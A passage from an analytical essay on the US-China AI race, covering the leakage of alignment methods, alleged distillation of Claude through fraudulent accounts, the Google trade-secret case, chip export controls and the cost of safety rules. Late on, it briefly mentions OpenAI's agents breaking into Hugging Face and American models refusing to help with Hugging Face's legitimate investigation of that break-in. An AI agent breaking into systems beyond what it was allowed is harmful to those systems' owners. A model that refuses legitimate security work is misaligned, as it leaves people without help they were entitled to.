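Chinese labs have kept the idea in later models but changed how they implement it. Breunig (2025) explains in *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* that Moonshot had one copy of its Kimi K2 model score pairs of answers from another copy against written rubrics. This closely resembles constitutional AI, but that doesn't prove Moonshot took the idea from Anthropic. According to *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai combines three kinds of reward: fixed rules, reward models that give a score, and models that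 write out a judgment. Z.ai also trains on answers written by people, much as OpenAI did in the first step of RLHF, to make the model's style more natural.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) departs furthest from the American original. DeepSeek dropped the usual RLHF reward model, had V4 judge its own answers against rubrics, and trained it to judge and to answer at the same time. The company says this needs only a small set of human annotations. V4 also uses two techniques that DeepSeek credits to American publications from 2025. One, from OpenAI, caps certain values inside the network to keep training stable. The other, on-policy distillation, comes partly from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. For the distillation, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, had a single student model write answers, and adjusted the student toward the probabilities that the specialists gave to each next word.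 Neither technique is alignment research, but they show that a Chinese lab can adopt a useful American publication in about a year or less.

Constitutional AI appeared in a DeepSeek report two years after the method was published. That delay overstates how hard the method was to copy, because DeepSeek was founded only in 2023 and may have used it before reporting it.

How much of a gain leaks depends on how long the rival takes to adopt the method. Suppose a method stays useful for three years before something better replaces it. A rival that adopts it after two years gets a third of the benefit, and one that adopts it after one year gets two thirds. In the earlier example, a unit of safety work returned 1.5 units of capability. If two thirds of that leaked, the investor would keep an advantage of only 0.5 units from the 1 unit it put in, so its lead would shrink by 0.5. The loss would be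 smaller if the capability research it could have done instead would also have leaked.

### Chinese methods and models in American hands

Leakage also helps the United States. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with an algorithm called PPO, which usually needs a second model, about as large as the first, to predict how well an unfinished answer will score. DeepSeek published a simpler version, GRPO, that does without the second model. It generates a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward *r* with the rest of the group:

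*A* = (*r* − the group's mean) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

If two of four answers are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. The correct answers therefore get an *A* of +1 and the wrong ones get −1, and training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The method saves a good deal of memory and computation, and any American developer could adopt it from the day DeepSeek described it. It is hard to tell how far the leading American companies did so, because they publish much less about their training than DeepSeek does.

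Smaller American groups' use of Chinese work is easier to trace. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere built s1.1-32B, one of the models in the safety tax experiments, by training an Alibaba model on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, drew on Alibaba's earlier results with on-policy distillation, so the work DeepSeek drew on from the start-up was partly based on that of a Chinese competitor.

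Open-weight models spread faster than methods because users can start working with them on the day of release. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes further training of Z.ai's GLM 4.6, with rewards based on rubrics written by experts. The model's score on new tasks of the same kind rose by 11.4 percentage points, more than the 7.05-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers did not need to pay for the original training. American frontier companies keep their best models closed, so open weights have mostly spread Chinese work abroad. This may be happening less, since Chinese developers now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China.

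Safety research also spreads between the two countries. SAVeR², the method for reducing the safety tax, came from Chinese researchers, and American companies are free to use it. If the American government restricted the exchange of alignment research, the United States would lose some of this Chinese work in return for whatever American work it kept from China.

### The distillation accusations

According to Just Security, three leading American developers disclosed in February 2026 what they considered large-scale copying of their models. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' answers. Anthropic gave the most detailed figures in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accusing three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more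 than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe rewordings |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China. The companies allegedly bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Nothing in the account is implausible, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses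 and campaigns for tighter controls on them.

Some of the dispute is about law and custom more than facts. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and legitimate, and that American companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects to the use of fake accounts and to copying that breaks its terms of service. In *2028*, Anthropic also asks for legislation to clarify that this kind of copying is illegal, which suggests that the law is still ambiguous.

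DeepSeek had addressed part of the charge before the 2026 accusations. In an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, it says that it trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include text from OpenAI's models, but admits that some of the pages contained many answers those models had written. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the examples for the next stage of training came from DeepSeek's own models. None of this answers Anthropic's complaint about Claude. But DeepSeek's admission shows that banning accounts cannot keep chatbots' answers out of a rival's training data, since users post them online and every developer trains on the web.

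Other Chinese sources, at least those Anthropic chose to cite, have been less defensive about distillation. An article in a state-owned outlet called it a "back door" that Chinese AI companies depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher described it as a shortcut that spares them from building their own data pipelines.

A company that copies a model's answers can begin on the day the model is released, without waiting for its developer to publish anything. Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and says that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. MiniMax still had to train and release its own model, so its customers would not have benefited for some time.

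### How much capability distillation can copy

The volumes alleged for MiniMax and Moonshot are large compared with what a developer needs. DeepSeek used 1.5 million examples in total to train V3 to follow instructions and solve problems. MiniMax's alleged exchanges with Claude amount to nearly nine times that number, Moonshot's to more than twice, and DeepSeek's to a tenth, although an exchange doesn't always produce a usable example.

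DeepSeek has also measured the effect of distillation between its own models. It trained an older model, V2.5, on data derived from an internal version of R1 and compared the result with the same model trained on ordinary short answers. The distilled version scored 83.2 rather than 74.6 on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, and 37.4 rather than 31.1 on LiveCodeBench. Its answers to the mathematics problems were almost twice as long, which makes it more expensive to run.

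Training a student model on a teacher's output is harder for a rival than for the company that built the teacher. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that training is more stable when the student can compare its own probabilities with the teacher's for every possible next word, but a customer who buys answers usually sees only the words the teacher produced. Anthropic can also hide some of Claude's reasoning. That is presumably why DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out, and why Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

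Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The figures make this plausible for MiniMax. They are weaker evidence about DeepSeek, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the exchanges and has documented much of its own engineering. DeepSeek may have taken more from OpenAI, however. To settle the question, someone would have to train the same Chinese model with and without answers from American models. The experiment on V2.5 comes closest, and it suggests a gain that matters on hard problems but doesn't replace a developer's own research.

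### Whether alignment travels with the answers

Anthropic says that models made by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is a reasonable argument, because what the copy learns depends on which questions the copier asks. A company that collects only Claude's answers about programming never sees it refuse to help with a weapon, so its model will learn Claude's programming habits but not the refusal.

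But some alignment does transfer. Every useful answer from Claude reflects training to follow instructions and give people what they asked for, and a model that imitates enough of these answers will pick up the same habits. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against rubrics, using it as a reward model. That copies Claude's judgment of what makes a good answer, which is nearly all that RLHF produces. The alleged 150,000 exchanges are few compared with the other campaigns, but DeepSeek needed only 172,000 examples for both of R1's reward models.

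Anthropic says DeepSeek also asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from such subjects. A developer can therefore use an American model's alignment to give a Chinese model aims that the American model's makers would reject.

A company that copies a model could also copy its refusals, since the safety tax experiments needed only a thousand examples. But refusals in another model's wording damaged reasoning more in those experiments, so copying safeguards may reduce capability more than if the company developed its own. That would give a company in a hurry another reason to leave them out.

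### Hiring and the Google case

The best-documented theft is the one Rosenblatt and Berg mention in their op-ed. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centers use to train large models. Ding was negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and later founded his own company in Shanghai. Prosecutors said he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

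In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

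The trade secret counts stood, and each carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October, the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Beijing firm that invests in start-ups. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

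The most important fact for the race is that Ding copied files for almost a year and was arrested 22 months after the first upload. It is unclear what China gained. None of these accounts mentions a model or a supercomputer that Ding's company built with the files, and the files concerned computing infrastructure, not alignment. The case shows that a fairly clumsy insider could get secrets out of one of the richest technology companies in the world. It is weak evidence of how much capability moves this way, partly because a skillful thief would be less likely to end up in court.

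Lawful hiring leaves even less evidence. An engineer who changes employers remembers what worked and what failed, and the knowledge of what failed is often more valuable. No file transfer records any of it. Ding's case shows some of the demand for such people. He had the start-up's offer, and he also applied to a talent program sponsored by the Shanghai government, promising to help China's computing power compete internationally.

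### Why the benefit of security stays at home

When a company stops an employee from copying files or an intruder from downloading a model's parameters, its rivals learn nothing they can use. The company also keeps more of every other gain from alignment or capability research. In the formula for the lead, security lowers *s*, the share of a gain that reaches the rival, for many projects at once.

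Suppose a developer makes twelve months of progress in a year and a quarter of it reaches China. Security measures that cut that share to a fifth would save 0.6 months of lead. But they might also slow the developer's own work, for example by making researchers wait for access to data. Judged only by their effect on the lead, the measures would be worthwhile if they slowed that work by less than 0.6 months. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the size of the real leak.

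Security has less effect on the other channels. A published paper can't be made secret again, and a company that sells a model's answers has to show them to customers. Anthropic has responded to distillation with software that looks for suspicious patterns of requests, stricter checks on some kinds of account, and changes meant to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. It also shares technical warning signs with other developers and cloud providers. Some of the benefit goes to its American competitors, but this doesn't reduce the national lead.

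Protecting an AI model's parameters from theft also reduces the danger to everyone, because a thief could remove the model's safeguards. But secrecy about what an AI model can do may encourage racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's theoretical model, a firm that could hide its progress had more to gain from racing while others held back. A government could require strong security for the parameters and still publish its test results.

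### What to share

The kinds of safety work differ mainly in how a rival country obtains them and in what benefit the funding country keeps.

| Kind of safety work | How a rival gets it | Documented delay | What the investor keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published alignment methods | By reading the paper | Two years at most for constitutional AI at DeepSeek | A head start |
| Unpublished training practice | Hiring, theft, copied answers, or its own research | About four months between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 | Details that the answers don't reveal |
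| Published evaluations | By running the tests | None | Knowledge of its own models' faults |
| Security | Hardly at all | Not applicable | Most of the benefit |

The second row is evidence against trying to protect a lead by keeping methods secret. OpenAI did not say how it had trained o1, which it released in September 2024, yet DeepSeek had a comparable model by January 2025. Constitutional AI took longer to reach China, even though it was public. One explanation is that developers are quicker to adopt what they want more, and in 2024 they wanted reasoning more than harmlessness. DeepSeek may also have learned from the answers of OpenAI's models, as OpenAI alleges, in which case keeping the method secret protected even less.

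Evaluations are the easiest work to share. A developer can use a test to find out whether its model helps people make biological weapons, but the test doesn't make the model more capable. A rival can misuse a test by training its model to pass it, and the ArenaHard example shows how easily training drifts toward a benchmark. So far the sharing has been lopsided. Anthropic says that by 2025 only three of thirteen leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results.

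Deciding whether to publish an alignment method is hard when the method also makes a product better. Publishing it lowers the chance that a rival's model will cause a disaster that harms both countries, but also gives the rival the capability gain. Suppose publication would reduce the chance of such a disaster by one percentage point and shorten the lead by a month. It would be worth doing if the disaster were more than a hundred times as bad as losing the month. Someone who fears that a misaligned system could kill millions of people would find this an easy choice. An official who thinks a disaster is unlikely and the lead is decisive would keep the method secret.

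The one percentage point is not guaranteed. DeepSeek adopted constitutional AI and trained a separate reward model for safety, but a later version of R1 was still easy to jailbreak in CAISI's 2025 test. The models might have been worse without those methods. Even so, a rival that can use a published method to make its models safer still decides how much effort to put into doing so, whereas it will probably use any method that helps sell its products.

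This creates a dilemma for the advocates. If Rosenblatt and Berg are right that alignment research accelerates capability, a government that wants to beat China has a reason to classify the research. Chinese developers would then build powerful systems without some of the best methods for controlling them. If the capability gain is small, the United States can publish freely and lose little, but it can't expect to win the race through that research.

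## Chips, export controls and the size of the American lead

Even an alignment method that stayed entirely in American hands would matter to the race only if its benefit were large compared with the existing American lead and the other factors that change it. Compute is probably the strongest of these factors. The main American policy affecting compute is export controls, which limit the sale or rental of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to foreign buyers.

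### The lead in months

Evaluators usually measure the lead by how long ago an American model first matched the best current Chinese model. Epoch AI, a research institute, does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. CAISI made a similar comparison for DeepSeek V4 Pro, summarized in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026). Britain's AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones on cybersecurity tasks, and Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026) quotes the results. Other estimates are expert judgments. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, gave one in the Council's interview *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), and Volz and Metz's *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (2026) reports the usual view among Western experts.

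| Estimate | What it compares | Period | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, in Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI, in Clark | Open-weight and closed models, cyber skills | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations | Chinese and American models overall | July 2026 | 6 to 8 months |
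| Volz and Metz | Chinese and American models overall | September 2026 | About 6 months |

The American lead has narrowed unevenly. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, Jordan Schneider, founder of the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated that the lead was 18 months when ChatGPT came out, narrowed to nine, widened to 12 and had narrowed again to about six by July 2026. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, three points behind the best American model (박, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models the next month, and Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap might be as much as nine months. This evidence best fits a lead of about six months, perhaps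 somewhat more since November.

### Why the estimates disagree

Some reports make the two countries look almost level. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between their top models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent.

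A small percentage gap between two models' scores can represent months of progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scores about 152 on Epoch's index, so a model eight points behind it trails by about 5 percent. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate eight points take about seven months. Percentage gaps also shrink as tests get easier. If one model answers 97 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 94, the gap is about 3 percent, although the second model makes twice as many mistakes.

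The choice of tests matters too. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3 in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 19 on which the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 also beat both in outside tests of front-end coding, the design of what users see on a website. Axios based the title of *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) on results like these.

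K3 did much worse in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test published a week after the model's release. UK AISI and CAISI asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The strongest American models ran code of their choice in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so they measured more ability than a customer could have used. They also had to estimate K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark, because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited what they could run.

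Either country can release open-weight or closed models, so comparing the two kinds is not the same as comparing China with the United States. According to Epoch AI (2026), the best open-weight models have trailed by four months since January 2026, compared with an average of seven months for Chinese models since 2023. The gap between the countries also depends on when it is measured, since it is narrowest just after a Chinese release and widens with the next American one. Every estimate here relies on models that outsiders can test, which can exclude the newest ones. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, two months before it released Fable 5 to the public.

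### The lead in compute

In late 2025, the writer Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the United States had ten times as much compute as China. Schneider gave a similar figure for July 2026, 10 or 12 to 1, but compared China with the rest of the world, including countries that are not American allies, and counted access to rented computing as well as chips.

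Anthropic's *2028* paper instead cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The falling ratio means that Chinese factories are not catching up, though their output could still be growing. For example, the ratio would halve if Nvidia tripled its production while Huawei raised its own by half.

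Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years, yet the best Chinese models are only about six months behind. The mismatch is larger than these figures suggest, because more developers share the Chinese chips. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes dozens of Chinese companies building competitive models, while three American companies compete at the frontier. A typical Chinese developer therefore probably has less than a tenth of the compute of an American leader. Chinese developers most likely stay so close by copying, through published methods and distillation.

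Compute also limits what a country can do with a model it already has. Schneider points out that serving a model to millions of users takes far more computing power than training it. He thinks the compute ratio is a better guide than the model gap to what each country will gain from AI over ten years.

### Controls from 2022 to 2026

The first controls, in October 2022, restricted exports of the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia responded by selling China slower chips that stayed within the limits, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, extended them to more chips and more countries. Exporters now needed a license to sell controlled chips to any company with its headquarters or parent company in China, wherever the buyer was located, according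 to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Alexander dates the steep fall in China's chip supply to this period. Chinese developers fell back on stockpiled and smuggled chips.

The many changes to export controls in 2025 had less effect than one might expect. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide rules for chip exports and also covered the parameters of some advanced closed models (Faegre Drinker, *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, 2025). Companies had until May 15 to comply, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the new requirements.

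In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to the firms they own. It suspended the rule for a year in November, after President Trump met Xi Jinping and China suspended its own new limits on exports of rare earths and magnets. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (Blank Rome, 2025) describes the exchange. US technology controls now depended partly on what else the United States needed from China.

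In January 2026 BIS loosened the controls on chips themselves. It began to review applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), the sales carried a 25 percent tariff and a 50 percent cap on volume. An independent laboratory also had to check every shipment, and sellers had to list any remote users in China. Few of these chips seem to have arrived at first, because Beijing reportedly turned the H200s away to protect its own chipmakers.

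Meanwhile Chinese companies were renting computing power abroad. In May 2026 BIS confirmed in guidance that a Chinese-owned company needs a license even for chips it receives outside China, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) reported. But a Chinese developer could still rent time on a foreign company's chips. The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 to end this, and in November the Commerce Department acted.

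The new rule took effect on November 19. It requires a license for advanced chips in any data center that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American companies operating there. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to make limits on remote access match those on physical shipments, and credited the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

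### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling has been large enough to change the compute ratio. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, for the computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. These figures imply that smuggled chips would make up about two thirds of the computing power China added.

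Individual cases are consistent with smuggling on this scale but can't confirm it. Anthropic's paper notes that federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. House Democrats are seeking records on whether officials mishandled an investigation in Singapore involving Megaspeed and Nvidia chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Alexander puts the bureau's budget for stopping smuggling at about $50 million a year, a fiftieth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case.

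Renting chips was easier, and much of it was legal until November. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on controlled American chips in Southeast Asia. The White House said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand, but it gave no public proof, and the model was by then a political issue in Washington. The best Chinese models of 2026 are therefore better evidence about American chips in other countries than about Chinese chips. McGuire concludes that China is becoming more dependent on American technology.

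### What losing remote access would do

Moonshot usually makes a major release about every six months. It expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai missed its planned November release of a very large model, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The new rule could delay it until 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described the chip controls and the blocking of distillation as arriving together, which will make it hard to tell later how much either one achieved. The two also support each other, since distillation can otherwise undercut the chip controls, as Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026)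 observed.

Doubling the time between Moonshot's releases could widen the American lead in two ways. First, its newest model would be older on average. Suppose each model is six months behind on the day it appears. With a release every six months, the newest model is between six and 12 months behind at any time, or nine on average. With a release every 12 months, the average is 12. Second, each model might improve on the last by only as much as it did when releases were six months apart, in which case Moonshot would fall another six months behind every year. Other Chinese developers could fill the gap between its releases, but the rule applies to them as well.

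Early signs suggest that the rule is having some effect. Data centers in Asia have been looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and The Business Times reported that the hourly rent of an Nvidia B300 chip fell by 7 percent between the end of October and late November. But Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the rule's first week, and the company says a new design allows the model to match others three or four times its size.

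### Safety rules compared with chip sales

Alexander mainly argues that people who want to beat China worry about safety rules when they should worry about chips. He looked at the safety bills under discussion in 2025, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These mostly require large developers to publish a safety policy, test for catastrophic abilities, report dangerous results and protect whistleblowers.

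He estimated the cost from the budgets of two nonprofit testing groups, METR and Apollo Research, which he put at $5 million and $15 million a year. OpenAI might pay $25 million for the same work, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more that he expected GPT-6 to cost. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would raise the total to perhaps 1 percent of training costs. He allowed another 1 percent for later demands, such as outside audits. If a country has ten times its rival's compute and pays 2 percent more for each training run, it can train a model about 9.8 times as large as its rival's (10 ÷ 1.02).

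He then compared this with chip policy. Under the Institute for Progress projections, letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China freely would cut the American advantage in new compute to about twofold. The exported chips would also be unavailable to American companies.

Both effects can be expressed in units of time. If every tenfold increase in an advantage is worth 12 to 24 months, then a factor *k* is worth log₁₀ *k* times 12 to 24 months.

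| Change | American compute advantage | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules that add 2% to costs | 10 → 9.8 | 3 to 6 days |
| Safety rules that add 10% to costs | 10 → 9.1 | 15 to 30 days |
| Free sale of advanced chips | 10 → 2 | 8 to 17 months |

The last row exaggerates how quickly the loss would happen. Alexander's starting figure compares all the compute each country has, but his twofold figure compares what each would add in a year. If the United States starts with ten units and China with one, and they add ten and five over a year, the totals are 20 and 6, a ratio of about 3.3. Free sales would have to continue for years to bring the ratio close to two.

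Events in 2026 came closest to the projection in which smuggling continues. Enforcement never became strict enough to produce the projected 31-fold advantage, and the January rule allowed only some sales, of chips less advanced than Nvidia's best. Schneider's July figure of 10 or 12 to 1 is close to the Institute for Progress's projection with smuggling, although he was counting something different. Alexander's comparison holds up fairly well. The choice between strict enforcement and free sales changes the American advantage in new compute by a factor of about 15, far more than any safety rule he considered.

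### How large an alignment gain would have to be

Gains from alignment research can be measured in the same units. A method that lets American developers get the results of *m* times as much compute has the same effect on their models as *m* times as many chips. If a bad decision about chips cut the American advantage from tenfold to twofold, *m* would have to be 5 to restore it, provided that none of the gain reached China.

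Leakage raises the requirement steeply. If a share *s* of the gain leaks, Chinese developers get a multiplier of *m*ˢ. The American advantage is then 2 × *m*¹⁻ˢ, which equals 10 when *m* is 5 raised to the power 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). The method therefore has to be worth 7.5 times as much compute if a fifth of the gain leaks, 25 times if half leaks, and 125 times if two thirds leaks. In the half-leakage case, a 25-fold gain for the United States means a fivefold gain for China.

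Only the InstructGPT result looks large enough, since contractors preferred the smallest version's answers to those of a GPT-3 model about 135 times its size. But the training made the model more useful, not more knowledgeable, and the gain can't be repeated because every serious developer in both countries has used such training for years. Nobody has shown a new alignment method worth five times the compute on hard problems, let alone 25 times.

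The gains from alignment research look much larger when compared with the cost of safety rules. If the rules raise an American developer's costs by 2 percent, a method worth 2 percent more compute would offset them, or 4 percent if half the gain leaks. Ordinary improvements in training could easily be that large. So alignment research might well make up for the cost of the accompanying rules but still fall far short of compensating for selling China the chips.

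### Delays in 2026

Alexander's estimate covers testing and paperwork, but the safety measures that caused the largest setbacks in 2026 were delays. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, and a government order under the export control laws then suspended access to it until July 1. Cain (2026) pointed out in *China has subverted the AI race* that Moonshot released Kimi K3 fifteen days after the suspension ended. The suspension took up most of the 22 days between June 9 and July 1. At Alexander's rate for converting time to compute, 22 days is equivalent to losing 7 to 15 percent of compute, several times his estimate for safety rules.

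The framework that the White House showed to developers in August could slow them more, because it gives the government 30 days to examine a model before the public can use it. If that added a full month to every release, the delay would be equivalent to losing 10 to 21 percent of compute, or a sixth of a six-month lead. However, participation is voluntary, and a developer can do its own final testing during the same month.

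These figures apply to the lead in what customers can use. Neither measure stopped a developer from training its next model, so the lead inside the laboratories may not have changed. The suspension was also an emergency order, unlike anything in the bills Alexander assessed. His estimate of 1 to 2 percent seems reasonable for those bills but too low for a system in which the government can hold back a finished model. He allowed for such an error by also considering a figure of 10 percent. Even 20 percent would leave an advantage of more than eightfold.

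Safety measures can also drive customers away without delaying anything. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, American models refused to help because the requests resembled hacking. According to Cain, Hugging Face's security team used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead. A better-aligned model would have recognized that the investigation was legitimate, so the incident supports more alignment research even though a safeguard caused the problem.

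Alexander thinks rules on the use of AI are more likely to help China than rules on training it. His example is Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires institutions that use AI in their decisions to assess it for discrimination every year. A company that spends billions on training can absorb a fixed cost, but a school or small business may decide not to use AI at all. He expects China to accept somewhat weaker models for a decade and try to win by putting them into factories, drones and public services first.

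### How safety rules might help

Alexander also gives four reasons why safety rules could widen the lead. The first is that they could improve security. SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft, which could discourage carelessness, although a reporting requirement is weaker than a mandatory security standard.

Second, people worried about AI safety want chips to carry tags that reveal their location. Governments would need these tags to monitor a future agreement to pause, and the tags would make smuggling harder in the meantime. This could help the American lead more than the rules hurt it. If smuggled chips are two thirds of what China adds, stopping 3 percent of the smuggling would raise the American advantage in new compute by about 2 percent, enough to offset the whole loss Alexander estimates. But a tag shows where a chip is, not who is renting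 it, so it would have done little to stop a Chinese developer from using a data center in Thailand.

Alexander's third reason is that visible American caution would strengthen the Chinese officials and researchers who want caution too. The fourth is that modest rules now could prevent a panicked response to a disaster later. The suspension of Fable 5 somewhat supports the fourth, since the government had no settled procedure for handling a model that alarmed it and used export law instead. A planned review might have taken just as long, but Anthropic and its customers would have known about it in advance.

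### Whether enforcement can lock in a lead

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It wanted the government to stop chip smuggling, close the offshore route, restrict chipmaking tools and their maintenance, and deter distillation. In its view, Chinese developers have world-class researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy, but a shortage of compute holds them back. A company with more chips can run more experiments and so discover better methods, and this advantage should compound as AI systems do more of the research.

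Anthropic gives no calculation for the 12 to 24 months, but Alexander's conversion yields almost the same range. The paper cites a study in which stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, and an elevenfold advantage converts to a lead of 12.5 to 25 months. So the forecast is roughly what we would expect if compute alone set the lead. Enforcement can't stop Chinese developers from reading papers or hiring experienced engineers, which makes the lower end more plausible unless the compounding is strong. The study's figure is only about a third of the Institute for Progress's 31, which shows how much these ratios depend on what each group counts.

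The best evidence for Anthropic's position comes from executives at leading Chinese laboratories, who have named the shortage of compute as a main obstacle and blamed export controls for it. One of them, at a large cloud company, said the impact of supplying China with restricted American chips would be "huge, really huge". The later reports about Moonshot and Z.ai also support this position. Anthropic has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors, but the executives' statements do not depend on its word.

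Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticizes the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He first disputes its timeline. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and the paper expects transformative AI by 2028. Ding treats this as a deadline that keeps moving. The two forecasts are compatible, since arrival in 2027 would also satisfy "by 2028", but he is right that the case for urgency depends on these dates.

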